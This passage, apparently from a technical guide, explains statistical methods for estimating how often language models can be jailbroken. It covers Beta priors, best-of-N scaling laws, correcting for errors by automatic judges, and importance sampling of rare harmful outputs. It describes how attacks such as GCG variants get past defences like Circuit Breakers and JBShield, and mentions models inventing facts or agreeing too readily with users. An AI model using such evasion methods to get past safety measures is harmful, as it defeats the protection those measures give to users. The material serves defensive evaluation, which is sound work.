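These figures cover the 200 standard behaviours. Both versions could produce the same texts, so GCG could already have found the additional failures. On the requests where standard GCG had already succeeded against the undefended Llama 3, a version that started from the earlier harmful responses reached a 50% success rate against Circuit Breakers.

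The objective mattered more than the gradient. On Llama 3, an attack that tried random word swaps and used the new objective to pick the best one did much better than standard GCG. VERA's small lead over GCG on this model (38.3% vs. 34.0%) may therefore be due more to GCG's weak objective than to any disadvantage of using gradients.

One reason for caution is that the same judge supplied the scores and counted the successes. HarmBench's rules forbid this because an attack can end up exploiting the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues used a different judge to guide a second gradient-based attack. In that attack, the new objective raised the ASR from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2. The improvement therefore doesn't depend entirely on using the same judge for both tasks, although doing so may affect how large it is.

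Even an attack designed for a particular defence can miss texts that would get past it. JBShield looks for two signals in a model's representations, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks, and blocks a text only if both are present. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B for versions of GCG that they had modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) modified GCG differently, to suppress both the signal for harmful content and the model's tendency to refuse. Their attack's ASR averaged 46.2% against the detector and was as high as 30.7% against the full defence.

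Derya and Sunar then built their own defence, and their strongest attack on it succeeded 7% of the time while using 13 times as much computation. The attackers knew everything about the defence, but somebody else needs to check the 7% because Derya and Sunar were testing their own work, as JBShield's developers were when they reported 0%. Both tests targeted a model from 2024.

A defence that appears to succeed can also fail when the attacker has a larger budget. Sampling 20 responses raised the success rate of Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack from just over half of the requests to all of them. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model trained to write the kind of text that GCG adds to requests. With 200 attempts per request, the model broke a version of Llama 2 with Circuit Breakers on none of 100 requests in one set, but on 10 of 520 in another. If the true rate were 1.9% in both sets,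 a test of 100 requests would have about a 14% chance of producing no successful attacks.

The automatic judge can also miss harmful responses. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 responses that the judge had labelled harmless and found that three were harmful. Using a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. HarmBench has one judge for developing attacks and another for the final test, and VERA used them as intended. But the development judge made 26 of the final judge's 41 errors on a set of hand-labelled responses.

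Judges can sometimes reasonably disagree about whether a response counts as a failure. Geisler and colleagues note that models with Circuit Breakers often begin to stutter late in a response. If the harmful part comes before the stuttering, one judge could count the response as a failure of the defence and another could count it as a success. A developer has to decide how to count such responses before the test, or the same responses could be used to argue either that the defence failed or that it worked.

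## Estimating a failure rate from attack attempts

Failed attacks limit how often a model can plausibly fail, but they don't prove that it is safe. Suppose a developer attacks the film-review classifier 100 times and it labels every review correctly. The observed failure rate is 0%, but a classifier that fails 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing this test. A Bayesian estimate starts with a probability distribution over the failure rate and updates it with the result of each attempt.

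### The Beta prior

Let θ be the probability that the target fails on one attempt. The usual prior for θ is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive numbers that the tester chooses. If the target fails k times in n attempts, the likelihood is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, Beta(α + k, β + n − k), so the tester only has to add the failures to α and the other attempts to β.

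With α = β = 1, the prior on the failure rate θ is uniform between 0 and 1. After 100 attempts without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 101), and the probability that θ exceeds u is (1 − u)^101. This probability is 5% at u = 2.9%, which is the 95% upper bound on θ.

The same posterior predicts future attempts. After n attempts without a failure, the chance that the next one also produces none is (β + n)/(α + β + n). Each further attempt without a failure adds 1 to n, so the chance of no failure in the next N attempts is

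(β + n)/(α + β + n) × (β + n + 1)/(α + β + n + 1) × … × (β + n + N − 1)/(α + β + n + N − 1).

With the uniform prior, the probability of no failures in the next 1,000 attempts is 101/102 × 102/103 × … × 1100/1101. The terms cancel to 101/1101, or 9%, so the chance of at least one failure is 91%. With a Beta(0.1, 1) prior, the product is 101/101.1 × … × 1100/1100.1, or 79%, so the chance of at least one failure is 21%.

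| | Beta(1, 1), uniform | Beta(0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Upper bound after 0 failures in 100 attempts | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 attempts | 91% | 21% |
| Average estimate after 5 failures in 100 attempts | 5.9% | 5.0% |

The two priors give similar estimates once the developer has seen five failures, but not when there are none. A hundred attempts without a failure make rates of several percent unlikely, but hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. How the probability is divided among low rates therefore depends mostly on the prior. The uniform prior is pessimistic for a model trained to resist attacks, even though it sounds neutral, because it gives a 99.9% probability to rates above 1 in 1,000.

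*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a set of priors and reporting the range of results. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. With just the two priors above, the classifier's reliability over the next 1,000 attempts would lie between 9% and 79%. A range that wide means 100 attempts were too few to support a claim about the next 1,000.

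Resampling the observed results, a common way to calculate a margin of error, doesn't work when no attempt has caused a failure, because resampling zeros only produces more zeros. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on chatbots, points out that the resulting interval of 0% to 0% is meaningless and gives an exact upper bound of 3.6% instead. With a uniform prior, the upper bound after n attempts without a failure is roughly 3/n, so a developer would need about 3 million attempts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. Importance sampling can sometimes reduce the number of attempts needed.

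### From 100 attempts to 1,000

A chatbot's failure rate usually varies from request to request. One harmful request may work on half of all attempts and another only once in 10,000. A best-of-N attack makes N independent attempts at each request and succeeds if any of them works. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which it succeeds, depends on how the per-attempt rates vary across requests as well as on their average. If every request works 1% of the time, 100 attempts will succeed on about 63% of requests. If 1% of requests always work and the others never do, the average is the same, but 100 attempts will succeed on only 1% of requests.

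Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a Beta distribution. (They are a different team from the Feng and colleagues who attacked Bayesian neural networks.) Each request has its own success rate θ, drawn from Beta(α, β), and withstands N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over the Beta distribution gives

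ASR after N attempts = 1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, this is close to

1 − C N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

After N attempts, most of the requests that remain unbroken have success rates below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The share of requests for which every attempt has failed therefore follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in N multiplies the share by 10^(−α). A small α means that many requests have success rates of almost zero, so the ASR approaches 100% slowly. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies slow growth.

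The values of α and β are maximum likelihood estimates based on the number of successes on every request. This approach is called empirical Bayes, because the data determine the prior. A fully Bayesian analysis would also put a prior on α and β.

The fitted prior lets a tester use results from other requests to estimate the success rate of one that has never succeeded. For an attack that randomly changes letters, run against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted values are α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. With this prior, a request that has failed 100 times has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 900 attempts. The uniform prior would give 90%, and Beta(0.1, 1) would give 21%.

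To predict the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts, Feng and colleagues take the share of requests on which the first n attempts all failed and multiply it by (n/N)^α. This gives the share on which all N attempts should fail, and the ASR is the remainder. If 100 attempts all failed on 30% of requests and α is 0.5, then 1,000 attempts should all fail on about 9.5%, for a predicted ASR of about 90.5%.

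They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true ASR after 1,000 attempts, then tried to predict it from a random 100 of those attempts. The table shows the results with HarmBench's own judge. ADV-LLM is a language model trained to write text that an attacker adds to a request.

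| Attack | Target | Fitted α | True ASR | Prediction without a prior | Prediction with the Beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
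| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Over all 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points with the Beta prior and 12.04 without it. The method without a prior takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher ASR than random changes after one attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who compared the two on single attempts would have picked ADV-LLM, even though it was the weaker attack after fifteen.

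### Problems with the power law

The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the others, the fit was borderline or too many requests had success rates near 0 or 1. The remaining errors were mostly underestimates, and the largest was 6 points. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values apply only to the requests, attack, target and judge in the test. One of their two targets, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024, and they didn't test the most expensive frontier models.

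Another problem is that the power law implies every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. *Depth, Not Breadth* needed this extension because some of its requests succeeded on almost every attempt, while many failed all 100. But a request that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 attempts can't reliably distinguish it from one that never succeeds. A prediction for 10,000 attempts therefore depends heavily on the value assumed for π.

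In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) rejects the power law. In his model, the logarithm of the success rate is roughly normally distributed across requests. This gives fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises with N instead of staying at α. His fitted values for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 imply an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. If he is right, a power law fitted to a short test will underestimate the ASR after many attempts, as Feng and colleagues' predictions tend to do.

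Biroli's model predicted results for 10,000 attempts from tests of up to 100 attempts. However, his targets were small open models from 2024, and most of his attacks added random noise to the input's embeddings, which an ordinary user can't do.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives the growth of the ASR from the distribution of success rates among the hardest requests. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success, the share of unbroken requests eventually falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. Biroli argues that the reported exponential drop may come from the limited size of the test sets. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that request is left, the chance that it remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

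### Better texts or more responses

A best-of-N attack uses all its compute on new attempts. GCG uses more than 99.99% of its compute to improve one text, then requests a single response. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) divide a fixed amount of compute between improving a text and making new attempts.

An earlier version of their paper, *Tail-aware Adversarial Attacks*, defines the attacker's goal as finding the input x that maximises

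average of max[h(y₁), …, h(yₙ)],

where y₁ to yₙ are independent responses to x and h is the judge's score for harm, from 0 to 1. The "tail" consists of the rare, most harmful responses. The attacker must also stay within a budget:

(steps × cost per step) + (responses × cost per response) ≤ budget.

This objective has no prior or posterior, but it does treat the target's response as a distribution instead of a single answer.

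Suppose a chatbot labels film reviews, and a developer has 100 units of compute to make it mislabel one. Each response uses 1 unit, and each step to improve the text uses 10. The chatbot mislabels the unaltered review 1% of the time, and each step raises that rate by one percentage point.

| Steps | Failure rate per response | Responses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 63% |
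| 5 | 6% | 50 | 95% |
| 9 | 10% | 10 | 65% |

Splitting the budget evenly works best here. A developer who took nine steps and then requested only one response would find a failure 10% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues added sampling to five attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and tested them on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. Sampling raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same compute, and matched the original attacks' success with up to 100 times less compute. In the earlier version of the paper, the gains on Llama 3.1 8B were 16 points for PAIR, 21 for AutoDAN and 37 for GCG.

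They also found that many ways of improving the text had little effect on how harmful the responses were. Some of the success that testers attribute to a clever search may therefore come from the number of attempts. The ranking of the target models could also change with sampling, so a test with one response each can make a less safe model look safer.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

More responses also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a target never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses. If the errors are independent, the judge has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request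 instead of stopping at the first.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, examined the judges in Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack automatically. Most of these judges follow simple rules, such as looking for certain phrases. They attacked three models, including GPT-5-mini, and had both Garak's judges and a language model assess the responses. The two kinds of judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six categories.

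Erez and colleagues then used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a reference for the 22 categories. The built-in judges agreed with it 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%, although the built-in judges agreed with it more often in four categories. GPT-5.2 itself agreed with human labels on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, all labelled by the paper's first author.

They conclude that an ASR can be off by as much as 33 points in either direction. This is closer to a worst case than a typical error, because they use the full share of disagreements as the margin of error, even though wrongly flagged responses and missed failures partly cancel out in an ASR.

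A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

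If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity flags 5% of responses, the estimated true failure rate is 0.01/0.86, or about 1.2%. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge would flag 50, but only about 10 of those would be real failures.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 2.3% if the specificity were 97%, and zero if it were 95%. A specificity estimate based on 200 harmless responses would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with a true failure rate of zero. A Bayesian version of the correction would put Beta distributions on the sensitivity, the specificity and the failure rate, so that the interval reflects the uncertainty in all three.

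A judge that misses most failures creates the opposite problem. If it flags none of 100 responses, the upper bound of 2.9% under a uniform prior applies to the rate of flagged responses, not the rate of failures. If the judge catches only one failure in five and never raises a false alarm, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies automatic judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, concludes that an observed rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless humans have independently labelled some of the data.

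Different judges also need different corrections. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a specialised classifier flagged too many responses, while general language models missed too many failures. Multiplying the ASR by the share of flagged responses that are real failures removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the missed failures.

A correction estimated on one attack may also be wrong for another. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish attack texts may cause a target to give incoherent answers, which some judges misclassify as successes. A gibberish attack could then have a higher ASR than one written in ordinary language even if both caused the same number of real failures.

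### Comparing models and attack types

An ASR also combines the effects of the target, the type of attack and the choice of requests. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used a Bayesian mixed-effects model to separate these effects. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni on 363 adversarial scenarios, presenting each scenario in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without an image. Nine people rated each response, giving 52,272 ratings. An attack counted as successful if a rater found the response at least mildly harmful.

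In simplified form, the model is

log-odds of success = target + attack type + language + … + scenario + rater,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. The dots stand for other factors, such as whether the scenario includes an image, and for interactions between factors. Each scenario has its own effect, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates. This lets the scenarios share information, much as requests do in Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. The rater effects account for some people being stricter than others.

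The scenario effects had a standard deviation of 1.74, which corresponds to a factor of 5.7 in the odds of success. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time in an average scenario, they would succeed 39% of the time in a scenario one standard deviation easier and 2% of the time in one a standard deviation harder. Two test sets with different scenarios could therefore produce very different ASRs for the same model.

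Role-play attacks had 3.1 times the odds of success of attacks that add noise or distractions (95% interval 1.5 to 6.0). The comparison between models was much more precise. Pixtral Large had 9.6 times Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of a more harmful rating (95% interval 9.0 to 10.4). Every model faced the same scenarios, so differences in difficulty largely cancel when comparing models, but each scenario used only one type of attack, and just 33 used noise or distractions. The interval for the model comparison is still probably too narrow, because the nine ratings of a response aren't independent and the analysis has no separate effect for each response.

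The observed success rates also show that the ranking of models depended on the language.

| Target | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, so the raters could account for part of the change. Ford and colleagues reply that if one group had simply been more lenient, all the rates would have moved in the same direction. That is a good argument against a general difference in strictness, but the groups could still have reacted differently to particular kinds of response.

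### When future attacks differ from the test

All these estimates assume that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make this assumption explicit with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the tasks that users will give the model. They also assume that every task starts in a new session, and say that agents whose tasks depend on earlier ones need a different kind of analysis.

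An operational profile suits ordinary users better than attackers, who can change their methods after seeing what fails. Suppose the developer of the film-review classifier has seen no failures in 100 attempts. With the Beta(0.1, 1) prior, the developer would estimate a 21% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000. But if ten of those 1,000 attempts use a new method that works half the time, the chance is at least 99.9%. More attempts with the old method would narrow the posterior but wouldn't make it more relevant to the new method.

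In tests of GPT-5 Mini by Nasr and colleagues, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks shows how much the attack method can affect the results.

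## Estimating failures too rare to observe by sampling

Attacks find rare failures much faster than random testing does, but the share of attack texts that succeed isn't the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by reweighting samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. A tester can therefore sample where failures are common and still estimate how often they occur overall.

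### The constant that attackers can ignore

The normalising constant Z of the posterior over failing texts is the target model's failure rate on texts drawn from the prior. Attackers don't need Z, but it is the number a tester wants to know if their prior describes the inputs of interest.

To estimate Z, the tester draws texts from another distribution q, called the proposal, and computes a weighted value for each one:

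w(x) = P(failure | x) P(x) / q(x).

The average of these values approaches Z as the tester draws more texts. If the proposal produces a text ten times as often as the prior does, that text counts a tenth as much.

In the example with three paraphrases of "Great character interaction", Z was 0.0194. Suppose the tester uses the plain version 20% of the time and the other two 40% each.

| Paraphrase | Prior × failure probability | Proposal | Weighted value |
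|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0009 | 0.2 | 0.0045 |
| Formal | 0.0090 | 0.4 | 0.0225 |
| Slangy | 0.0095 | 0.4 | 0.0238 |

The average is 0.2 × 0.0045 + 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.0238 = 0.0194. A tester who drew texts from the prior would average the failure probabilities themselves, which are 0.001, 0.10 and 0.95. Their average under the prior is also 0.0194, but they vary so much that the tester would need about 170 times as many texts for the same precision.

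If the proposal were the posterior, every weighted value would be 0.0194 and one text would be enough to estimate Z. But the tester needs q(x) to compute a weighted value, and the posterior probability of a text is its product divided by Z, so the tester would already have to know Z. In practice, testers look for a proposal that resembles the posterior and whose probabilities they can calculate or estimate.

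The tester also needs to know P(failure | x) exactly. This is easy for a classifier that always gives the same text the same label, because one run shows whether the probability is 0 or 1. The chatbot's answers vary, so a tester who runs it once per text can only count P(x)/q(x) for a failure and 0 otherwise. Sampling from the posterior is then no more precise than sampling from the prior. The plain version would fail once in 1,000 runs, but that failure would count as 19.4, a thousand times the correct average. With one run per text, the best proposal would use the plain version 43% of the time instead of the posterior's 5%.

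### Proposals that miss a kind of failure

Suppose the tester doesn't think of slang and uses the plain and formal versions equally often. The weighted values are 0.0018 and 0.018, which average 0.0099, about half the true rate. More samples would make the tester more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

If a proposal produces the slangy version once in 1,000 texts, its estimate is correct on average but hardly better in practice. A sample of 100 texts has a 90% chance of containing no slangy version. Without one, the estimate is about 0.01, and the tester has no warning that it is too low, because the observed values are all small and close together. If the sample does contain one, its weighted value is 9.5, and the estimate is about 0.1, five times the true rate.

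Mode collapse affects measurement as well as attacks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any method of finding failures can serve as an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights. A trained attacker model qualifies because it gives a probability for every text it writes. But if it has collapsed onto a few successful texts, the estimate will usually be far too low.

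### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested how well such estimates work when the true probability is known. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. An input caused a "failure", which was harmless, if the model's most probable next token was one particular token. The models always chose the most probable token, so a single run was enough to tell whether an input caused the failure.

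The prior was one of eight specified distributions, such as random English words, fragments of Python code or strings of hexadecimal digits, with each input token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and selected up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to roughly 65,000 runs, so plain random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

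Two of the methods use importance sampling:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes some input tokens more likely and others less likely, according to the average gradient of the target token's score. It still draws each position independently, so it can't represent a case where two tokens matter only in combination.
- Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) samples whole inputs with probability proportional to P(x) e^(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the target token's raw score and T controls how strongly the sampler favours high scores. It uses a gradient to propose word swaps, a step adapted from the GCG attack.

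Both methods therefore use gradients to make a probabilistic estimate. MHIS must also estimate the normalising constant of its proposal, which it does from the same samples. Wu and Hilton found that most of the error came from other steps.

The other two methods run the model on random inputs and extrapolate from its internal values, rather than searching for an input that produces the token. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses it to estimate how often the target token would score highest.

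Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the numbers in the model's last layer into two parts for each sampled input, then combines every first part with every second part. Suppose a film-review classifier fails when two numbers add up to at least 10. Three reviews give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5) and (1, 2), so none of them causes a failure. But the 6 from the first review and the 5 from the second add up to 11. This is the only one of the nine possible combinations that fails, so the estimated probability of failure is 1/9.

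Pairing the first part of each run with the second part of every run turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion combinations. If the two parts contribute equally to the failure, a tester needs about 32,000 runs to detect a probability of 1 in a billion. But the method assumes that the parts are independent. If the values that combine to cause a failure never occur together in a real input, the true rate could be zero.

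Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimated probability.

The score is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table shows the averages over the eight distributions. The first row shows the score when every token gets the same estimate, which is about the best random sampling could do.

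| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD on average, and QLD beat the bell curve. ITGIS was better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Individual results varied widely, though. For random Spanish text, MHIS had an error of 2.19 on the four-layer model, worse than QLD's 1.77.

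Even the best methods were imprecise. An error of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or nearly four times too low. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates using a curve fitted to tokens with known probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. A tester who didn't know the failure rate couldn't make that adjustment. The comparison slightly favours the importance samplers, which need gradients and a new set of samples for each token, whereas QLD can use one set for all tokens. But QLD still did worse even with many more samples, so its main problem is the independence assumption.

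The models are tiny and date from before 2025. A developer worried about one particular token could also block it, but harmful behaviour usually takes a whole response rather than a single token.

### Rare harmful responses to one request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a chatbot gives a harmful response to a fixed request. Here the uncertain quantity is the response, not the input. The prior is the chatbot's distribution over responses, and the likelihood is 1 if the judge calls a response harmful and 0 if not. Z is therefore the probability of a harmful response to that request.

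Suppose the chatbot labels a film review "negative" once in 10,000 runs. A tester who makes 500 runs has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. But if an altered copy of the chatbot says "negative" 20% of the time, 500 runs of the copy will produce about 100 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the average over all 500 runs is about 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that rate. A real response contains hundreds of tokens and can be harmful in many ways, so its weights vary far more.

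Angell and colleagues use a copy of the target model as their proposal distribution, shifting its internal representations so that harmful responses become more common. If the copy differed too much from the target, it would produce responses that the target would almost never write, and these would get importance weights close to zero. They therefore blend the copy with the original and choose the version q that is closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by KL(ideal ‖ q). This direction of the KL divergence penalises a proposal for leaving out failures. But they estimate the divergence from samples, so they would still miss a kind of harm that none of the candidate copies produces.

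The researchers first showed that rare failures happen often enough to matter. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests, all made without jailbreaks, for which the judge flagged at least one response.

| Target | Single most probable response | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
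| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models are from 2024, so their rates are historical. The judge's false alarms may also have inflated the last column. Importance sampling can't correct this, since it estimates how often the judge flags a response, rightly or wrongly.

Angell and colleagues checked importance sampling against direct sampling of 10,000 responses per request. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models, when asked ordinary but leading questions, invented facts or agreed too readily with users. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for excessive agreement, the rarer fault.

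Direct sampling is a weak check on estimates of very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. Ten failures in 10,000 responses give a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures. Some of their estimates are far below that range, including one of 5 in a trillion, which no practical amount of direct sampling could confirm. If the proposal missed a kind of harmful response, the true rate could be much higher.

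The failure rate for one request is also a poor predictor of the rate for the same request worded differently. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, the estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Llama 3.1 8B, 100 attempts produced a harmful response to 11% of a sample of requests in their original wording, but to 61% with the worst rewording of each.

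To predict the worst case among new requests, they combine the individual estimates. If a share F of requests has a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F^n.

With F = 99% and n = 200, for example, the chance is 87%. The predictions matched the results on held-out requests. But the split between the two sets was random across rewordings, so versions of the same original request probably appeared in both. Predicting failures on new topics would be a harder test.

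The method requires the target's weights, so only the developer of a closed model can apply it to that model. It also doesn't estimate how likely people are to send each text. In the three-paraphrase example, it could estimate the failure probabilities 0.001, 0.10 and 0.95, but the tester would still need the prior to combine them into the overall failure probability of 0.0194.

### Steering a text while the model writes it

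Angell and colleagues use one altered model for all requests. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo instead adjusts the sampling after every token. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed a version for language models. They want to sample finished texts from

σ(y) = p(y) φ(y) / Z,

where p is the language model and φ measures how strongly a text has the property of interest. If φ is the probability that a judge flags the text, σ is the posterior over failures and Z is the failure rate.

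The model writes one token at a time, but φ applies only to a finished text. A "twist function" therefore predicts, from an unfinished text, how likely the finished one is to have the property.

Suppose a model starts a film review with "Great" 90% of the time and "Odd" 10%. Reviews that start with "Great" are toxic 0.1% of the time, and those that start with "Odd" are toxic 5% of the time. The overall rate is 0.0009 + 0.005 = 0.0059. A perfect twist function would return 0.001 and 0.05 for the two openings, and the sampler would multiply these by the model's probabilities. It would then start with "Odd" 85% of the time instead of 10%, and choose each later word in the same way. Every finished review would be toxic and have a weighted value of 0.0059.

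In practice, the twist function is an imperfect neural network, so the sampler writes several texts in parallel to reduce the effect of its errors. After each token, the sampler can drop unpromising texts and copy promising ones, and it records the average weight at that step. The product of these averages is an unbiased estimate of Z even if the twist function is inaccurate, but the estimate then varies more.

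Zhao and colleagues can also bound Z. The logarithm of an estimate of Z is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. For an upper bound, they need an exact sample from σ. They rerun the sampler with that sample guaranteed to survive, and the logarithm of the new estimate is too high on average.

When each estimate uses a single text, the method reduces to ordinary importance sampling, and the three paraphrases illustrate how the bounds behave. The tester computes the lower bound by averaging log w over texts drawn from the proposal, and the upper bound by averaging it over texts drawn from the posterior.

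| Proposal (plain, formal, slangy) | Lower bound | True rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.017 | 0.0194 | 0.021 |
| 50%, 49.9%, 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.0194 | 0.35 |

The gap in the second row is wide because that proposal almost never produces the slangy version. Without exact samples, the tester would have only the lower bound and no evidence of this problem. A single exact sample may also fail to reveal it, since the sample has a 46% chance of being the formal version, which the proposal covers well.

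The simplest way to get an exact sample is to run the original model until it fails, which could take hundreds of thousands of attempts in Zhao and colleagues' main test. If a failure is too rare to observe at all, the upper bound that depends on such a sample can't be computed.

The test used a small model that writes children's stories, and a story counted as a failure if a classifier gave it a more than 99% probability of being toxic. Ordinary importance sampling from the unaltered model generally found no failures. The learned twist functions gave nearly equal upper and lower bounds. The sampler needed orders of magnitude fewer samples when it used the twist functions to choose each token than when it used them only to drop and copy texts.

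Zhao and colleagues then used their estimates of Z to compare samplers on a related task. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had a lower KL(q ‖ σ) than their own method, at 0.98 compared with 1.11. But their method had a lower KL(σ ‖ q), at 1.07 compared with 1.32, so it was less likely to miss some kinds of toxic story. The models they used are now obsolete, but a developer could use the same comparison to check whether a newer attacker model has collapsed.

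### Failures that no search can find

All these importance samplers have to produce at least one failure, or their estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give an extreme case in which that is impossible in practice. The function SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen string. But because the output looks random, it is easy to estimate the probability of any particular string as 1 in 2^256.

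This is why the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, is more interested in methods like QLD than in the samplers that beat it. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives three situations in which such estimates could help:

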